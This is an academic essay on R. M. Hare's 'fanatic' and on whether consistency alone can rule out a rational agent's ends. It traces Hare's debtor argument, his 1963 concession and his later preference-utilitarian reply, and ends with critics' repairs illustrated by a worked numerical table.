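# Moral fanaticism and whether consistency alone limits a rational agent's ends

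## The fanatic and the kinds of consistency

The Oxford philosopher R. M. Hare (1919–2002) used "fanatic" to mean someone who holds an ideal so firmly that he accepts its application to himself, however much this harms him or others. The usual example is a Nazi who believes that all Jews ought to die, and who would accept his own death if he turned out to be a Jew. Most people want to say that such a man has gone wrong, but it is hard to say where, because arguments from consistency work well against people who make exceptions in their own favour, and he makes none.

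In *Toleration and Fanaticism*, a chapter of *Freedom and Reason*, Hare (1963) contrasted ideals with interests and took the fascist as the extreme case of a person who tramples on other people's interests for an ideal. The blog post *Universal Prescriptions and Preference Utilitarianism* (2008) raises the awkward question of whether Hare must then say that the fanatic makes no error. The more general question is whether consistency alone can rule out any aim, however cruel or odd.

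The word "fanatic" has other uses. Locke, Hume, Kant and other early modern writers applied it to people who refuse to expose their ideal to rational criticism, whereas Hare's fanatic may be willing to argue, and may argue well. In decision theory, "fanaticism" concerns tiny probabilities of huge value. *In Defense of Fanaticism* (Wilkinson 2020) defends preferring a minute chance of an arbitrarily large amount of moral value to a guaranteed modest amount. This differs from Hare's fanaticism because someone can have that preference and wish everybody well.

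### Ends and the requirements on them

An end, or final goal, is something an agent wants for its own sake and not as a means to something else. If a man saves money to buy a boat, wants the boat so that he can sail, and wants to sail for no further reason, then sailing is one of his ends.

We can criticize someone's ends by appealing to either a substantive or a formal requirement. A substantive requirement is a requirement to want, avoid or do some particular thing, such as a requirement not to want another person's agony for its own sake. A formal requirement concerns only how a person's attitudes fit together. Philosophers usually draw this distinction in terms of rationality. In *Fitting Things Together*, a review of Alex Worsnip's book of the same name, Way (2022) explains that a person is substantively rational when she responds correctly to the reasons she has, and structurally rational,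 or coherent, when her attitudes fit together.

A critic needs to know less about someone to see that her attitudes clash than to see that she has strong reasons against what she is doing. Someone who stakes her life savings on a horse race has strong reasons against it, but her beliefs and intentions may be consistent. In *Structural Rationality*, an entry in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, Kiesewetter and Worsnip describe a woman who intends to go to medical school, believes that she must sit the entrance exam to get in, and does not intend to sit it. A critic can see that something is wrong without knowing her grades, her finances or whether she would enjoy being a doctor, and the same would be true of any other goal and necessary step. Critics also don't have to agree about what is worth wanting or believing. Kiesewetter and Worsnip imagine Ravi, who believes that all taxes are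 illegitimate but that income taxes are legitimate. A left-liberal and an anarcho-capitalist will disagree about which belief he should keep, but they can agree that the two clash.

Formal requirements look so promising against the fanatic because a critic can appeal to them without first settling a disagreement about values. A liberal and a Nazi agree on very little about what matters, but if the Nazi's attitudes conflicted with one another, the liberal could still show him that they did.

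Some philosophers, among them T. M. Scanlon and John Broome, reserve the word "rational" for structural rationality. On their usage a perfectly coherent Nazi is rational, and the complaint against him must be that he ignores decisive reasons rather than that he is irrational. Others call him irrational for ignoring those reasons, even if he is coherent. Kiesewetter and Worsnip note that it is debatable how much of this dispute is only about how to use the word. The question about consistency is the same on either usage.

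### Four kinds of consistency

Demands for consistency come in several kinds, and an argument that works with one may fail with another. An invented example helps distinguish them. Nora runs a society that rents out garden plots, and one of her tenants, Piet, has let his plot go to weeds.

Suppose Nora thinks that every tenant who neglects a plot for a year ought to lose it. She also thinks that Piet has neglected his for a year and that he ought to keep it. These three judgements cannot all be right, so she has broken the requirement of logical consistency among judgements. Kiesewetter and Worsnip discuss a possible exception to this requirement, the preface paradox, in which an author believes each claim in her book but also believes that the book must contain a mistake. Her beliefs are inconsistent, but many philosophers do not consider them unreasonable.

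Fit between means and ends is different because it connects beliefs to intentions. Suppose Nora intends to clear Piet's plot by Friday and believes she can do so only if she hires a digger today, but she does not intend to hire one. Her beliefs don't contradict each other, but she lacks an intention that her other attitudes require.

Coherence of preferences concerns how Nora ranks her options. If she prefers evicting Piet to fining him, fining him to warning him, and warning him to evicting him, her preferences are circular. Each preference might be sensible on its own, but together they expose her to a money pump, in which someone could charge her a small fee for each swap to an option she likes better. After three swaps, she would be back where she started with less money.

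Universalizability, the kind of consistency Hare made famous, is the rule that a moral judgement about one case commits the speaker to the same judgement about every case with the same general features. If Nora judges that Piet ought to lose his plot, she cannot also judge that she ought to keep hers in a case just like his where she is the neglectful tenant. She can't justify different judgements merely by pointing out that she is Nora. She may point to a general difference, such as having been ill all summer, but then illness has to excuse Piet too.

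The rule can have as many exceptions and special conditions as she likes and still pass Hare's test, as long as it contains no proper names. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Richard Mervyn Hare* credits Hare with separating two properties that Aristotle and Kant had confused. A principle is universal if it mentions no individual, and it is more general the wider the class of acts it covers. "Always give true evidence" is less general than "Always tell the truth" but equally universal.

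Hare was sure that universalizability belongs with the other three kinds of consistency. Lemasters, in *Hare on Universalizability*, quotes his claim that offences against it are "logical, not moral". On this view, universalizability only forces people to choose between judgements that contradict each other, and no substantive moral principle follows from it. Coetzee (1992), in *Form and Substance in R.M. Hare's Utilitarianism*, doubts that consistency alone requires universalizability. In one of Hare's own examples, a British chancellor squeezes the economy because doing so improves Great Britain's balance of payments. The chancellor may apply this reason in every case that comes up and never contradict himself. The reason still fails Hare's test, because it names a country and would not carry over to another country in the same position. Likewise, Nora could always live by the rule that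 whatever suits Nora ought to happen, and never be inconsistent.

Universalizability requires like judgements about like cases, and it bars proper names from the account of what makes cases alike. The demand for like judgements comes from the idea that value judgements rest on reasons. Hare derived the ban on names from the meaning of the word "moral", but Coetzee argues that Hare's defence of the ban never shows what supports it. Coetzee's criticism seems right as far as it goes, and it matters because an argument that relies on the ban relies on more than bare consistency. This may be why universalizability is missing from Kiesewetter and Worsnip's inventory of structural requirements, although they do not claim that the inventory is complete.

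An ordinary bigot tends to fail at least one of these tests. He finds reasons to exempt his own family from the rule, or he wants a result but is unwilling to do what it requires. Hare's Nazi, as philosophers describe him, passes them all. He judges that all Jews ought to die, including himself if he is one. He takes the steps he believes necessary, he consistently ranks his racial ideal above his own life, and his principle contains no proper names. Perhaps few real people have ever been like this, but the question is whether consistency itself rules him out.

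### Repairing an inconsistency

An inconsistent fanatic need not give up the fanaticism to become consistent, because a consistency requirement normally forbids a combination of attitudes but leaves open which one to give up. Nora can make her judgements consistent either by relaxing her rule about neglected plots or by evicting Piet.

A fanatical official might believe that everyone of a certain descent ought to die, yet quietly leave a childhood friend of that descent off the deportation list. He would be inconsistent, and he could fix this either by abandoning the belief or by adding his friend's name to the list.

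Philosophers have argued at length over how to state such requirements, and the argument bears on how bad the news is. Kiesewetter and Worsnip use the case of Ava, an environmental activist who has come to believe that she ought to extinguish all human life, and who does not intend to do it. Let B stand for her belief, I for the intention she lacks, and R(...) for "rationality requires that...". There are two ways to write the requirement that people intend what they believe they ought to do:

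- Narrow scope: if B, then R(I).
- Wide scope: R(if B, then I).

The narrow-scope version, together with Ava's belief, implies that rationality requires her to intend to extinguish human life. If people also have reason to do whatever rationality requires, Ava has given herself a reason for mass killing merely by adopting a crazy belief. The wide-scope version does not obviously imply this, and she can comply with it either by forming the intention or by dropping the belief. Many philosophers prefer the wide-scope version for this reason. Defenders of the narrow-scope version object that it seems more rational to form an intention because you believe you ought to than to drop the belief because you lack the intention. Their opponents reply that this objection is about what people may base their attitudes on, which needs separate rules.

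The dispute matters less for the fanatic than it might seem, because neither requirement steers Ava away from the killing. The narrow-scope one points her towards it, and the wide-scope one is neutral. Even that neutrality may fail in a case Kieran Setiya has pressed, where Ava cannot give up her belief. Forming the intention is then her only way to comply, so any reason she has to be coherent looks like a reason to form it. Michael Bratman replies that the reason to be coherent does not apply to an agent who cannot change the attitudes in question. Both the objection and the reply are contested, but they concern an agent who resembles Hare's fanatic in being unable to give up a terrible conviction.

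Stephen Darwall discussed a related case in 1983. Jo intends to kill Jay in the most violent way possible, believes that this means using a cleaver, and does not intend to use one. Jo is incoherent, but on Darwall's account this gives Jo no reason to pick up the cleaver, because coherence is a separate requirement that implies nothing about reasons. The account therefore doesn't require anyone to approve of a murderer for being methodical. But it also implies that pointing out Jo's incoherence gives Jo no reason to spare Jay.

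Michael Smith and Julia Markovits hold, roughly, that an agent's reasons depend on what would move her once she had corrected every incoherence in her attitudes. If this correction led all agents to the same ends, consistency would limit ends after all. Kiesewetter and Worsnip also report the obvious worry that there is typically more than one way to make the correction, so the theory either leaves it radically unclear what reasons anyone has or implies that there are reasons for almost anything. An argument that consistency defeats the fanatic must therefore show both that his attitudes clash and that he cannot remove the clash by keeping his ideal and giving up something else.

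### Two questions about the fanatic

Writers on the fanatic often treat two questions as one. The first, discussed so far, is whether a person can hold any principle at all without inconsistency. The second is whether the fanatic's commitment is moral at all, rather than an obsession or a very grim taste. The answers can differ. He might be perfectly consistent in a commitment that isn't moral, or he might consistently hold a moral view that is false.

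Hare holds that a judgement is moral because of its form, so the fanatic's judgement counts as moral. Lemasters accepts this and adds that dedicated monarchists and Nazis can use Hare's formal thesis as well as anyone, provided they would accept the worse position for the sake of their principle. Alasdair MacIntyre, whose objections Lemasters reviews, argued against Hare that a moral judgement need not be universalizable. A pacifist may say that he ought to take no part in war and yet decline, on moral grounds, to condemn responsible people who fight. Coetzee argues that universality is not sufficient either, since "One ought always to plant ericas in acid soil" applies to everyone and names nobody but is advice about gardening rather than a moral judgement.

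Peter Singer, another critic Lemasters discusses, thought the definition of "moral" mattered little. A man might buy a Mercedes while others starve because he believes that people should stand on their own two feet. If "moral" meant "concerned with suffering and happiness", he could no longer call his principle moral, but he would still act on it. Singer's point also applies to the Nazi, since a definition that kept him from calling his principle moral would not stop him from acting on it.

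But the definition matters to Hare's strategy. He holds that universalizability binds only people who make moral judgements, so an amoralist, who makes none, is exempt. If the fanatic's commitment is not moral, universalizability does not bind him either, and a critic can appeal only to the other three kinds of consistency.

In 1963 Hare conceded that the fanatic escapes his argument, but he later argued that nobody who fully took in what other people want could go on holding a fanatical ideal that overrides those wants. David Hume's followers hold that an agent can coherently have any end. Kant's followers look for a contradiction in willing the fanatic's principle as a law for everyone, and their critics reply that this test is empty. Other philosophers argue that anyone who acts, or who values anything, is already committed to norms that the fanatic violates. Still others think the limit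 lies in what a person can intelligibly value or call moral, rather than in consistency.

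## Hare's first answer: the fanatic escapes

In *Freedom and Reason*, Hare tried to show that two people can argue rationally about what ought to be done even if they share no moral principles. He thought such argument could rest largely on the meaning of "ought", which he took to have two parts, universalizability and prescriptivity.

### Prescriptivity

Moral judgements are prescriptive if sincerely accepting one commits the speaker to wanting it acted on. Hare defined prescriptivity through imperatives (Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy). On his account, "A ought to pay" entails "Let A pay", so nobody can sincerely accept the judgement and reject the imperative.

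In *What Use Is Moral Philosophy?* (1972), an Open University television discussion with Hare, the Oxford philosopher Anthony Kenny compared "ought" judgements with two simpler kinds of sentence. Someone who says "Pass the butter" is telling another person what to do, but need not want everybody in the same position to pass the butter. Someone who says "This paper is white" is committed to calling any similar paper white, but isn't telling anybody to do anything. Someone who makes an "ought" judgement is telling people what to do, and the judgement also applies to every similar case. Hare accepted this as a simplified summary of his position.

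The obvious objection is that people often fail to do what they admit they ought to do. A smoker may say that he ought to stop, mean it, and light another cigarette. Hare replied that such a person may be psychologically unable to stop, or may be using "ought" in a weakened sense that no longer prescribes anything. In a late article on weakness of will, he allowed that different things go wrong in different cases. Anyone who finds these replies too convenient will also doubt the rest of the argument, because Hare infers what people believe from what they are willing to have happen to them.

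### The debtor

In Hare's main example, A owes money to B, B owes money to C, and the law lets creditors send their debtors to prison for not paying. If B simply decides to send A to prison, there may be nothing to say to him. But suppose he also wants to claim that he ought to do it. Hare's argument then goes like this:

1. B judges, "I ought to put A in prison because he will not pay me."
2. By universalizability, B must accept that anyone in his position ought to imprison a debtor who will not pay.
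3. C is in that position towards B, so B must accept that C ought to put him in prison.
4. By prescriptivity, B must accept "Let C put me in prison."
5. B does not accept this, so he has to give up the judgement he started with.

B has to reject a moral judgement, but he doesn't have to replace it with another. According to Lemasters, the argument needs the facts of the case, the logic of "ought", B's inclinations, and enough imagination for B to take A's inclinations seriously. Hare argued that B, because he dislikes prison, cannot sincerely prescribe it for himself, and so cannot accept a principle that prescribes it for him. Hare said he was not deriving "B ought not to imprison A" from the fact that B dislikes prison, since he agreed with Hume that no "ought" follows from an "is".

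The debt to C makes the example vivid, but Hare thought the argument would work even if B had no reason to fear C, because a universal principle covers imaginary cases as well as real ones. If B owes nothing to anybody and knows that he will be rich until he dies, his principle still entails "Let me be put into prison if I am ever in A's situation", and he probably can't honestly accept that either.

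Such a creditor may protest that the opinions he would have in a situation he will never be in are irrelevant. Hare worded the question to block this reply. If we ask B, "What would you say if you were A?", B can answer that he would no doubt say something different, but that this isn't what he thinks now. Hare instead asks what B says now, in his own person, about a case in which he is in A's position. If B's answer conflicts with what he says about the actual case, he holds two inconsistent opinions at the same time.

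B also has to imagine A's position with A's likes and dislikes. Hare explained why with the example of a jazz trumpeter whose neighbour is listening to classical records. If the trumpeter asks himself whether he would mind a trumpet drowning out classical records, he will say he would be delighted, because they bore him. He has to imagine the noise as it would be for someone who loves the records. Hare concluded only that the trumpeter can't think his neighbour's interests count for nothing, not that he must never play when his neighbour is at home.

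Coetzee finds an unstated premise in the last step of the debtor argument. B cannot consistently combine his judgement about A with a refusal to go to prison himself, but he could become consistent by dropping the refusal, since a person can prescribe the frustration of his own desire without contradiction. Hare's conclusion follows only if B's desire to stay out of prison is stronger than his desire to imprison A. Hare supported this assumption by generalizing that people's inclinations about the most important matters tend to be the same. He observed that very few people like being starved or run over by cars.

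The premise is harder to defend when B owes nothing. If B is in debt, his own present desire to stay out of prison conflicts with his principle, but if he has no debts, he has to imagine having A's desire. Coetzee points out that putting oneself in another person's place does not by itself explain why that person's desire should take precedence over one's other desires about what should happen there. B might imagine A's terror accurately and still want, on balance, to go to prison if he were ever in A's place.

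Coetzee seems right that the argument needs this premise. The premise is true of most people, which is why the argument works against ordinary hypocrites, but a fanatic is someone for whom it is false.

### Refusing to judge, and principles made to measure

Hare considered ways B might try to escape. B might say "ought" without meaning to prescribe anything. He can then agree that C ought to imprison him, but his judgement about A no longer has any bearing on what to do. Or he might prescribe A's imprisonment and refuse to apply the same principle to himself. In that case, Hare said, B has given up any claim to justify his action morally.

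A more stubborn B could be an amoralist, who refuses to say whether he ought to imprison A and then imprisons him. Hare admitted that his argument doesn't work against the amoralist, because it can require B to withdraw a moral judgement but not to make one. By making no moral judgement, though, the amoralist gives up any claim that he is right to imprison A, and any moral complaint if C imprisons him.

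Few people consistently refrain from moral judgement. Someone who condemns other creditors but has no moral opinion about his own conduct must give a principle that separates the cases, or at least admit that there is one. Otherwise he must concede that his judgements about other people are not moral judgements either. This reply works against people who are amoralists only when it suits them. It achieves very little against the thoroughgoing amoralist, who can no longer offer a moral excuse for imprisoning A but can still keep him in prison.

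Hare expected most people in B's position to look for a relevant difference between the two cases instead. Suppose B says that debtors ought to go to prison unless they are left-handed, have a scar on the chin and were born during an eclipse, and B is the only such person alive. His principle contains no proper names, so it is universal in form, and he can add more details if someone else fits the description.

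Hare's reply again relies on imaginary cases. B has to imagine a case exactly like the real one except that he and A have changed places, so that A is the creditor with the scar and B is an unmarked debtor. If B won't accept going to prison in that case, he never believed that the scar made a difference. Adding more details doesn't help him, because the imaginary case can include them all. B may treat a feature as relevant only if he is prepared to do the same when someone else has it.

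Hare saw much the same special pleading in politics. According to *Ideas Endangering Peace*, a report in the New Zealand newspaper *The Press* on a public address he gave in 1966, he described the nationalist as someone who thinks it right to pursue his own country's interests with complete disregard for those of others. Nationalists can maintain this view by treating differences among nations as relevant, even when they are trivial, as they often are. Hare thought pure nationalism was easy to attack in argument if the nationalist was willing to think and was not also a fanatic.

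### The concession

A fanatical B says that people who don't pay their debts ought to go to prison, including A, and including himself if he can't pay C. The inference from his principle to "Let C put me in prison" is as valid as before, but he accepts the conclusion.

Hare suspected that many people who talk like this can do so only because their own debt is hypothetical. If B imagined debtors' prison properly, he might discover that he couldn't sincerely prescribe it for himself. But Hare did not claim that this would happen to everyone. A person who loathes prison more than anything else cannot sincerely say "Let me be put into prison", but people's inclinations can change, and someone may come to prescribe his own imprisonment, or even his own execution, for the sake of an ideal.

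Hare could have excluded the fanatic by making a concern for human happiness part of the meaning of "moral". In the Open University discussion, he told Kenny that he had deliberately left it out so that he could argue with people, such as followers of Nietzsche, who do not think human happiness is of prime importance. If he declared at the outset that they had no moral opinions, both sides would keep their opinions and the argument could never begin. This is a good reason to define "moral" by form alone, but the definition leaves Hare with nothing further to appeal to when someone meets the formal requirements and still reaches a monstrous conclusion. Philosophers who deny that the fanatic's principle is moral think this drawback outweighs the benefit.

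### Interests and ideals

In the debtor case, B wants his money and A wants his liberty, which Hare called a conflict of interests. An ideal, by contrast, is a view about what is excellent in a person or a society, and people can hold one without considering what anybody wants. Hare did not object to ideals as such, and he thought that morality in the broader sense includes pursuing ideals as well as reconciling people's interests.

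Imagining a change of places works well for conflicts of interests, because B usually wants something different when he imagines himself as the debtor. It works much less well against an ideal. A man who admires a racially pure society for its own sake may go on admiring it whichever place in it he imagines for himself.

Another of Hare's examples helps explain why the Nazi needs an ideal. A thief protests that the judge would not like to go to prison if he were the thief. The judge can reply that he also has to consider the people this thief would rob, and the victims of anyone who followed his example. A Nazi might try to answer in the same way by saying that the Jews endanger everybody else, but that factual claim is false. Without it, he has no interests of comparable weight to set against those of the millions of people he wants to kill, so he has to appeal to the ideal of a society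 without Jews and say that it is worth their deaths.

Berki, in *Interests and Moral Ideals*, argues that Hare's whole substantive doctrine depends on this contrast. On Berki's reading, Hare's liberal subordinates his ideals to a moral principle that takes interests into account, while the fanatic lets his ideals override interests. Berki calls the division "rigid and uncompromising", and it does look too sharp. The Nazi wants a society without Jews, perhaps more than he wants anything else, and it isn't obvious why this desire should not count as one of his interests. Hare later treated ideals as a kind of preference and based a new argument against the fanatic on that view.

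### The Nazi's ancestry

Hare tested the Nazi by imagining that we tell him, with evidence he can't fault, that he and his wife were both born to Jewish parents. Hare thought him very unlikely to answer that he and his family should go to Buchenwald, although he could say so without contradiction. If he refuses to say it, he does not really accept that all Jews ought to die, and he can't use that principle to justify killing anyone else. Hare then imagined telling the man that the evidence was forged and asking whether he still held his old opinion now that he had really faced the possibility.

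Ancestry is a good thing to vary because the Nazi can't dismiss it as irrelevant: under his own principle, descent decides who should live. He might try a tailored exception for people of Jewish descent who have served the party well, but then he has to say whether he would extend it to every other Jew with the same record.

But a Nazi who hears the news and goes into hiding hasn't clearly failed the test. He may say that he ought to report to the camp but is too cowardly to do it, just as the smoker says that he ought to stop. Hare could reply that the man is insincere. But Hare had already allowed that people can be psychologically unable to do what they sincerely think they ought to do, and terror of death could plausibly make them so. The test may therefore count some sincere fanatics as hypocrites.

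The test is too easy in another way, because it changes the man's ancestry but not his convictions. He has to imagine being a Jew who is still a Nazi. He may find this quite bearable, since he would die for something he believes in. The trumpeter had to imagine having his neighbour's tastes, so the Nazi should likewise imagine being a Jew who wants to live, loves his children and despises Nazism.

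The purest fanatic would pass this harder test as well. Speaking now, as himself, he would say that he ought to die in that case too, however much he would then want to live. Hare meant his later argument to rule out this answer.

### How rare are real fanatics?

Hare conceded the logical point but held that fanatics were rare. *Kant and the Sincere Fanatic* (1978) quotes his remark in *Freedom and Reason* that people who would accept everything their principle implied in order to prevent racial mixing "are surely very few". In his 1966 address he said that no argument could compel a real fanatic to abandon his fanaticism, but that real fanatics were so few that nobody needed to worry.

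In the same address he said that "fanatics of a sort", such as Nazis, racists and Stalinists, were not rare. Whole nations sometimes adopted their policies. He blamed propaganda and muddled thinking, because fanatical proposals often combine elements that an ordinary person cannot separate. A Nazi speech might combine a false claim about a conspiracy, an appeal to German interests and an ideal of racial purity. Evidence can refute the conspiracy claim, and the debtor argument can be used against the appeal to German interests. Hare claimed that most people would abandon the policy once they saw that only the ideal was left to support it.

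This may be true, but Hare did not offer much evidence for it, and no experimenter could ethically run his test on real people. History doesn't settle the matter either. Many people have died for causes, but a soldier who dies for his country dies on the side he believes in. Hare's fanatic has to accept death as one of the people his cause condemns, and a willingness to be a martyr is little evidence that someone would accept that.

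Even if a survey confirmed that fanatics are rare, that would be only limited reassurance. If researchers put Hare's question to a random sample of 1,000 people and all of them recoiled, the true proportion of fanatics could still be as high as about 3 in 1,000 at the usual 95 per cent confidence level. That is 300,000 people in a country of 100 million. The harm they did would depend on their power. Hare thought that a nuclear war would require a combination of nationalism and fanaticism in one or more countries.

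No survey could settle whether the fanatic's position is consistent. If there were no fanatics, that would be a fact about human psychology, and someone who did accept his own destruction for an ideal would still not be contradicting himself. Finding a real fanatic would not prove his position consistent either, because people can hold contradictory beliefs for years without noticing.

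## Hare's second answer: full knowledge of others defeats the fanatic

In *Moral Thinking* (1981), Hare argued that nobody who really knows what a victim wants can still say that he himself ought to die if he were in the victim's place. Someone who fully knows how badly another person wants to live, Hare claimed, must want just as badly to be spared if he were that person. The fanatic would then have a strong desire that opposed his ideal and would have to weigh one against the other.

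Coetzee considers this the most dramatic change in Hare's thinking, because the argument now also relies on a claim about what it takes to know another person's mind.

### From knowing to wanting

Hare explained the argument with a parking problem. A driver wants to park, but someone else's bicycle is in the way, and its owner would mildly dislike having it moved. The argument has four steps, and the first two are familiar from the debtor case:

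1. If the driver judges that he ought to move the bicycle, he also prescribes moving it in the imaginary case where he and the cyclist have changed places.
2. He has to imagine that case with the cyclist's character and desires.
3. Once he fully knows how much the cyclist minds, he has an equally strong preference of his own that the bicycle should stay put if he is ever in that position.
4. He now has two preferences that pull in opposite directions, and he deals with them as he would with any conflict among his own desires, by letting the stronger one win.

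The driver wants to park more than the cyclist minds having the bicycle moved, so the driver ought to move it. Hare compared this with a case in which the car and the bicycle belong to the same man, who finds it a nuisance to move the bicycle but a worse nuisance not to park. He moves the bicycle, and nobody finds his decision puzzling. Hare held that for someone who knows all the facts, a conflict between people, however many, becomes a conflict within one person. The result is preference utilitarianism, the view that people ought to do whatever best satisfies the preferences of everyone affected, with equally strong preferences counting equally.

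Allan Gibbard, an American philosopher, named the principle behind the third step "conditional reflection". It holds that if someone fully knows what he would prefer in a hypothetical case, he now has a preference about that case with the same direction and strength. The new preference concerns only the hypothetical case, so the driver does not come to want the bicycle left alone today.

Hare arrived at the principle by starting from a tight connection between suffering, believing that one is suffering, and wanting it to stop (Elstein 2013, *Prescriptions and Universalizability*). If a man says he knows exactly what it would be like to be on fire but does not care whether it happens to him, we will probably conclude that he doesn't know. Hare then extended the point from suffering to preferences of every kind. He also thought the word "I" was partly prescriptive, so that anyone who thinks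 of a person in an imagined situation as "I" already takes that person's side to some extent.

It is difficult to say how far imagining oneself as another person means adopting that person's preferences. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy uses the example of Napoleon. If imagining oneself as Napoleon meant taking his side completely, nobody could prescribe that all men like Napoleon should be defeated, because Napoleon did not want to be defeated. Hare needs a weaker identification, which gives Napoleon's preferences some weight but no more than those of anyone else whose position one imagines. It is hard to see how the meaning of "I" could determine that weight so exactly.

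According to Elstein, J. L. Mackie distinguished three things Hare might mean by universalizing a judgement: ignoring who is who, imagining oneself in other people's places, and imagining oneself there with their preferences. Mackie thought that only the first was plausible as a matter of meaning, and that utilitarianism needed the third. Hare's 1981 argument in effect accepts this. Universalizability only stops people from giving weight to who is who, and a separate premise, conditional reflection, brings in other people's preferences. If that premise fails, Hare has no better answer to the fanatic than he had in 1963.

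### What becomes of the fanatic

In the new theory, an ideal is one preference among others. It differs from an ordinary desire in what it is about, but its moral weight depends on how many people hold it and how strongly. A man who lets his own ideal override other people's stronger desires gives a preference extra weight because it is his, which Hare regarded as a kind of egoism.

Hare classified fanatics by whether they had engaged in critical thinking. In his sense, this means working out what to prescribe from the logic of the moral words and the facts, including facts about what other people want, without relying on moral intuitions. An impure fanatic has not done this and holds his principle without having asked whether anything justifies it. Hare replies that we can still argue with him, because he has not yet faced the facts. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy describes the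 more likely kind of fanatic as imprudent, since he neglects his own interests or those he would have in other positions.

A pure fanatic is someone who has thought critically and kept his opinion. Munzer (1984), in *Intuition and Security in Moral Philosophy*, reports Hare's claim that a pure fanatic whose opinions conflict with utilitarianism is "not even a theoretical possibility". In Hare's view, if the fanatic fully knows what everyone wants, he acquires matching preferences, and balancing them gives him the utilitarian answer. He then gives up his ideal unless his desire for it outweighs everything his victims want, in which case utilitarianism recommends it too.

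Hare's argument guarantees that a clear-headed fanatic and a utilitarian will agree, but the utilitarian could be the one who changes his mind. Hare thought it very unlikely that anyone's ideal would be strong enough for that, so his reassurance still depends on a fact about human psychology, as it did in 1963. But the fanatic now has to want his ideal more than all his victims together want to escape it, whereas in the earlier argument he only had to want it more than he wanted his own life.

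Hare expressed the guarantee through imaginary beings he called archangels, who have superhuman knowledge and powers of thought and no partiality towards themselves. He claimed that they would never disagree in their moral judgements. Sobel, in *'Objective Prescriptions', A Possible 'Patch' for Universal Prescriptivism*, recognises that this result would be very useful to Hare but doubts that its premises are true by virtue of the meanings of "ought" and "I". Hare needs them to be true in this way, because otherwise a fanatic who rejects one may be mistaken without being inconsistent.

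### Three people and a bicycle ride

Rabinowicz (2009), in *Preference Utilitarianism by Way of Preference Change?*, tests the argument on a case with three people. A teacher has agreed to meet two students, John and Mary, at no fixed time, and hears that they are already waiting for him. The weather is beautiful, and he would much rather cycle to the department than drive. Hare assumed that we can measure everyone's preferences on one scale. In this case, the teacher's preference for cycling is +4, John's is −3 and Mary's is −2. The total is −1, so a preference utilitarian would tell him to take the car.

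After imagining all three positions, the teacher has three preferences of his own: +4 about the actual situation, −3 about the situation in which he is John, and −2 about the situation in which he is Mary. Schueler and Persson, two critics whose objection Rabinowicz develops, noticed that these preferences are about different situations, so they do not compete and need not be added up. Someone who wants an umbrella if it rains and sunglasses if it doesn't has no conflict to resolve. If the teacher cycles, he gets what he wants in the actual situation and frustrates none of his preferences about the imaginary ones, because they are not happening.

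What Rabinowicz calls the no-conflict problem lets the fanatic escape Hare's argument even if conditional reflection is true. The fanatic can sincerely want to be spared in the case where he is the victim and still want the killing to go ahead in the actual case.

Universalizability should help, because a moral judgement has to prescribe the same thing for all three situations. The teacher therefore needs a single preference that covers them all, but it is hard to say which one. Hare's own procedure was to extend one preference at a time. The teacher applies his wish to cycle to John's situation, where +4 outweighs −3, and then to Mary's, where it outweighs −2, and concludes that he may cycle. He never compares his preference with the students' combined −5, which would outweigh it. Elstein thinks Schueler misread Hare's two-person argument, which does bring the two preferences together in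 the imaginary case, but he agrees that the procedure goes wrong with three people.

Persson suggested a veil of ignorance, a device used by John Rawls and John Harsanyi. The teacher pretends not to know which of the three situations is the actual one, gives each a probability of one third, and works out how well cycling would satisfy his preferences on average. The average is (4 − 3 − 2)/3, or −1/3, so he should drive. Persson saw that the veil is an awkward addition to Hare's theory, because people are supposed to form their preferences using all the relevant information, and behind the veil they ignore some of it. Rabinowicz adds that people won't really accept a conclusion if they only pretended to accept the premises.

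Rabinowicz and Bertil Strömberg had proposed a different repair in 1996. They wrote the teacher's preferences as a list, (+4, −3, −2), and looked for the uniform list (x, x, x) that differs from it least. The idea comes from theories of belief revision, which tell people to change their minds no more than they have to. The answer depends on how we measure the difference between two lists. With Euclidean distance, the ordinary straight-line kind, the teacher has to minimize

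(4 − x)² + (−3 − x)² + (−2 − x)².

Setting the derivative to zero gives 3x = 4 − 3 − 2, so x is −1/3, the average of the three preferences. The average always has the same sign as the total, so this method gives the same verdict as utilitarianism for any number of people.

City-block distance adds up the differences, ignoring their signs, like the length of a walk along a grid of streets. With an odd number of preferences, the closest uniform list repeats the middle value, here −2, so by this measure too, the teacher should drive. But the two measures can disagree. For the list (+6, 0, −3), averaging gives +1 and city-block distance gives 0. City-block distance would still give 0 if the 6 were 600, because the middle value would not change.

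Elstein's own repair is to extend all the preferences at once. The teacher applies +4, −3 and −2 to every situation, so each situation contains all three preferences. These conflict, and he can balance them in the ordinary way to get −1. In *Hare and Moral Thinking*, Lebon reads Hare as making a similar move, in which universalizing turns a preference about what should happen "were I in his shoes" into a preference about what should happen now.

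Rabinowicz thinks this version is closer to Hare than minimal revision and begs fewer questions. But he asks why the teacher should universalize each preference separately, since only moral judgements have to be universal and a preference is not yet a moral judgement. Elstein answers that when someone counts a preference towards a moral judgement, he treats it as a moral reason, and a moral reason must hold in every similar case. This seems right about people who count the preference, but it is less clear why the fanatic has to count it, because people have plenty of preferences that they don't regard as reasons for anyone to act.

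Zeno Vendler thought that none of these repairs was necessary. He argued that when the teacher imagines being John, he imagines the actual situation from another point of view, so all his preferences concern the same situation and conflict from the start. Rabinowicz objects that conditional reflection expresses a person's concern for himself, whereas on Vendler's account the teacher is no longer imagining himself. Elstein believes that Hare's argument can be restated in terms of points of view, but he objects that Vendler's version doesn't use universalizability and has to assume impartiality between people, which is a substantive principle.

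### The fanatic in numbers

The methods give more sharply different results when applied to a fanatic. The following figures are invented, and neither Rabinowicz nor Elstein made this calculation. Suppose a fanatic wants a persecution to go ahead with strength +10, and each of his five victims opposes it with strength −8. He knows all this perfectly, so by conditional reflection he acquires five preferences of −8 about the situations in which he is one of the victims. In a second case, he is more fervent and his own preference is +50. A positive result means the persecution ought to go ahead.

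| Method | Fanatic at +10 | Fanatic at +50 |
|---|---|---|
| Extending one preference at a time | +10 | +50 |
| Persson's veil of ignorance | −5 | about +1.7 |
| Minimal revision, Euclidean distance | −5 | about +1.7 |
| Elstein's simultaneous extension | −30 | +10 |
| Minimal revision, city-block distance | −8 | −8 |

If the fanatic extends one preference at a time, his own preference prevails even at +10, because it is stronger than each victim's taken separately. It would still prevail if there were five million victims. The veil, averaging and simultaneous extension all rule out his end at +10, since his victims' preferences add up to −40. All three justify it at +50, and he breaks even at +40.

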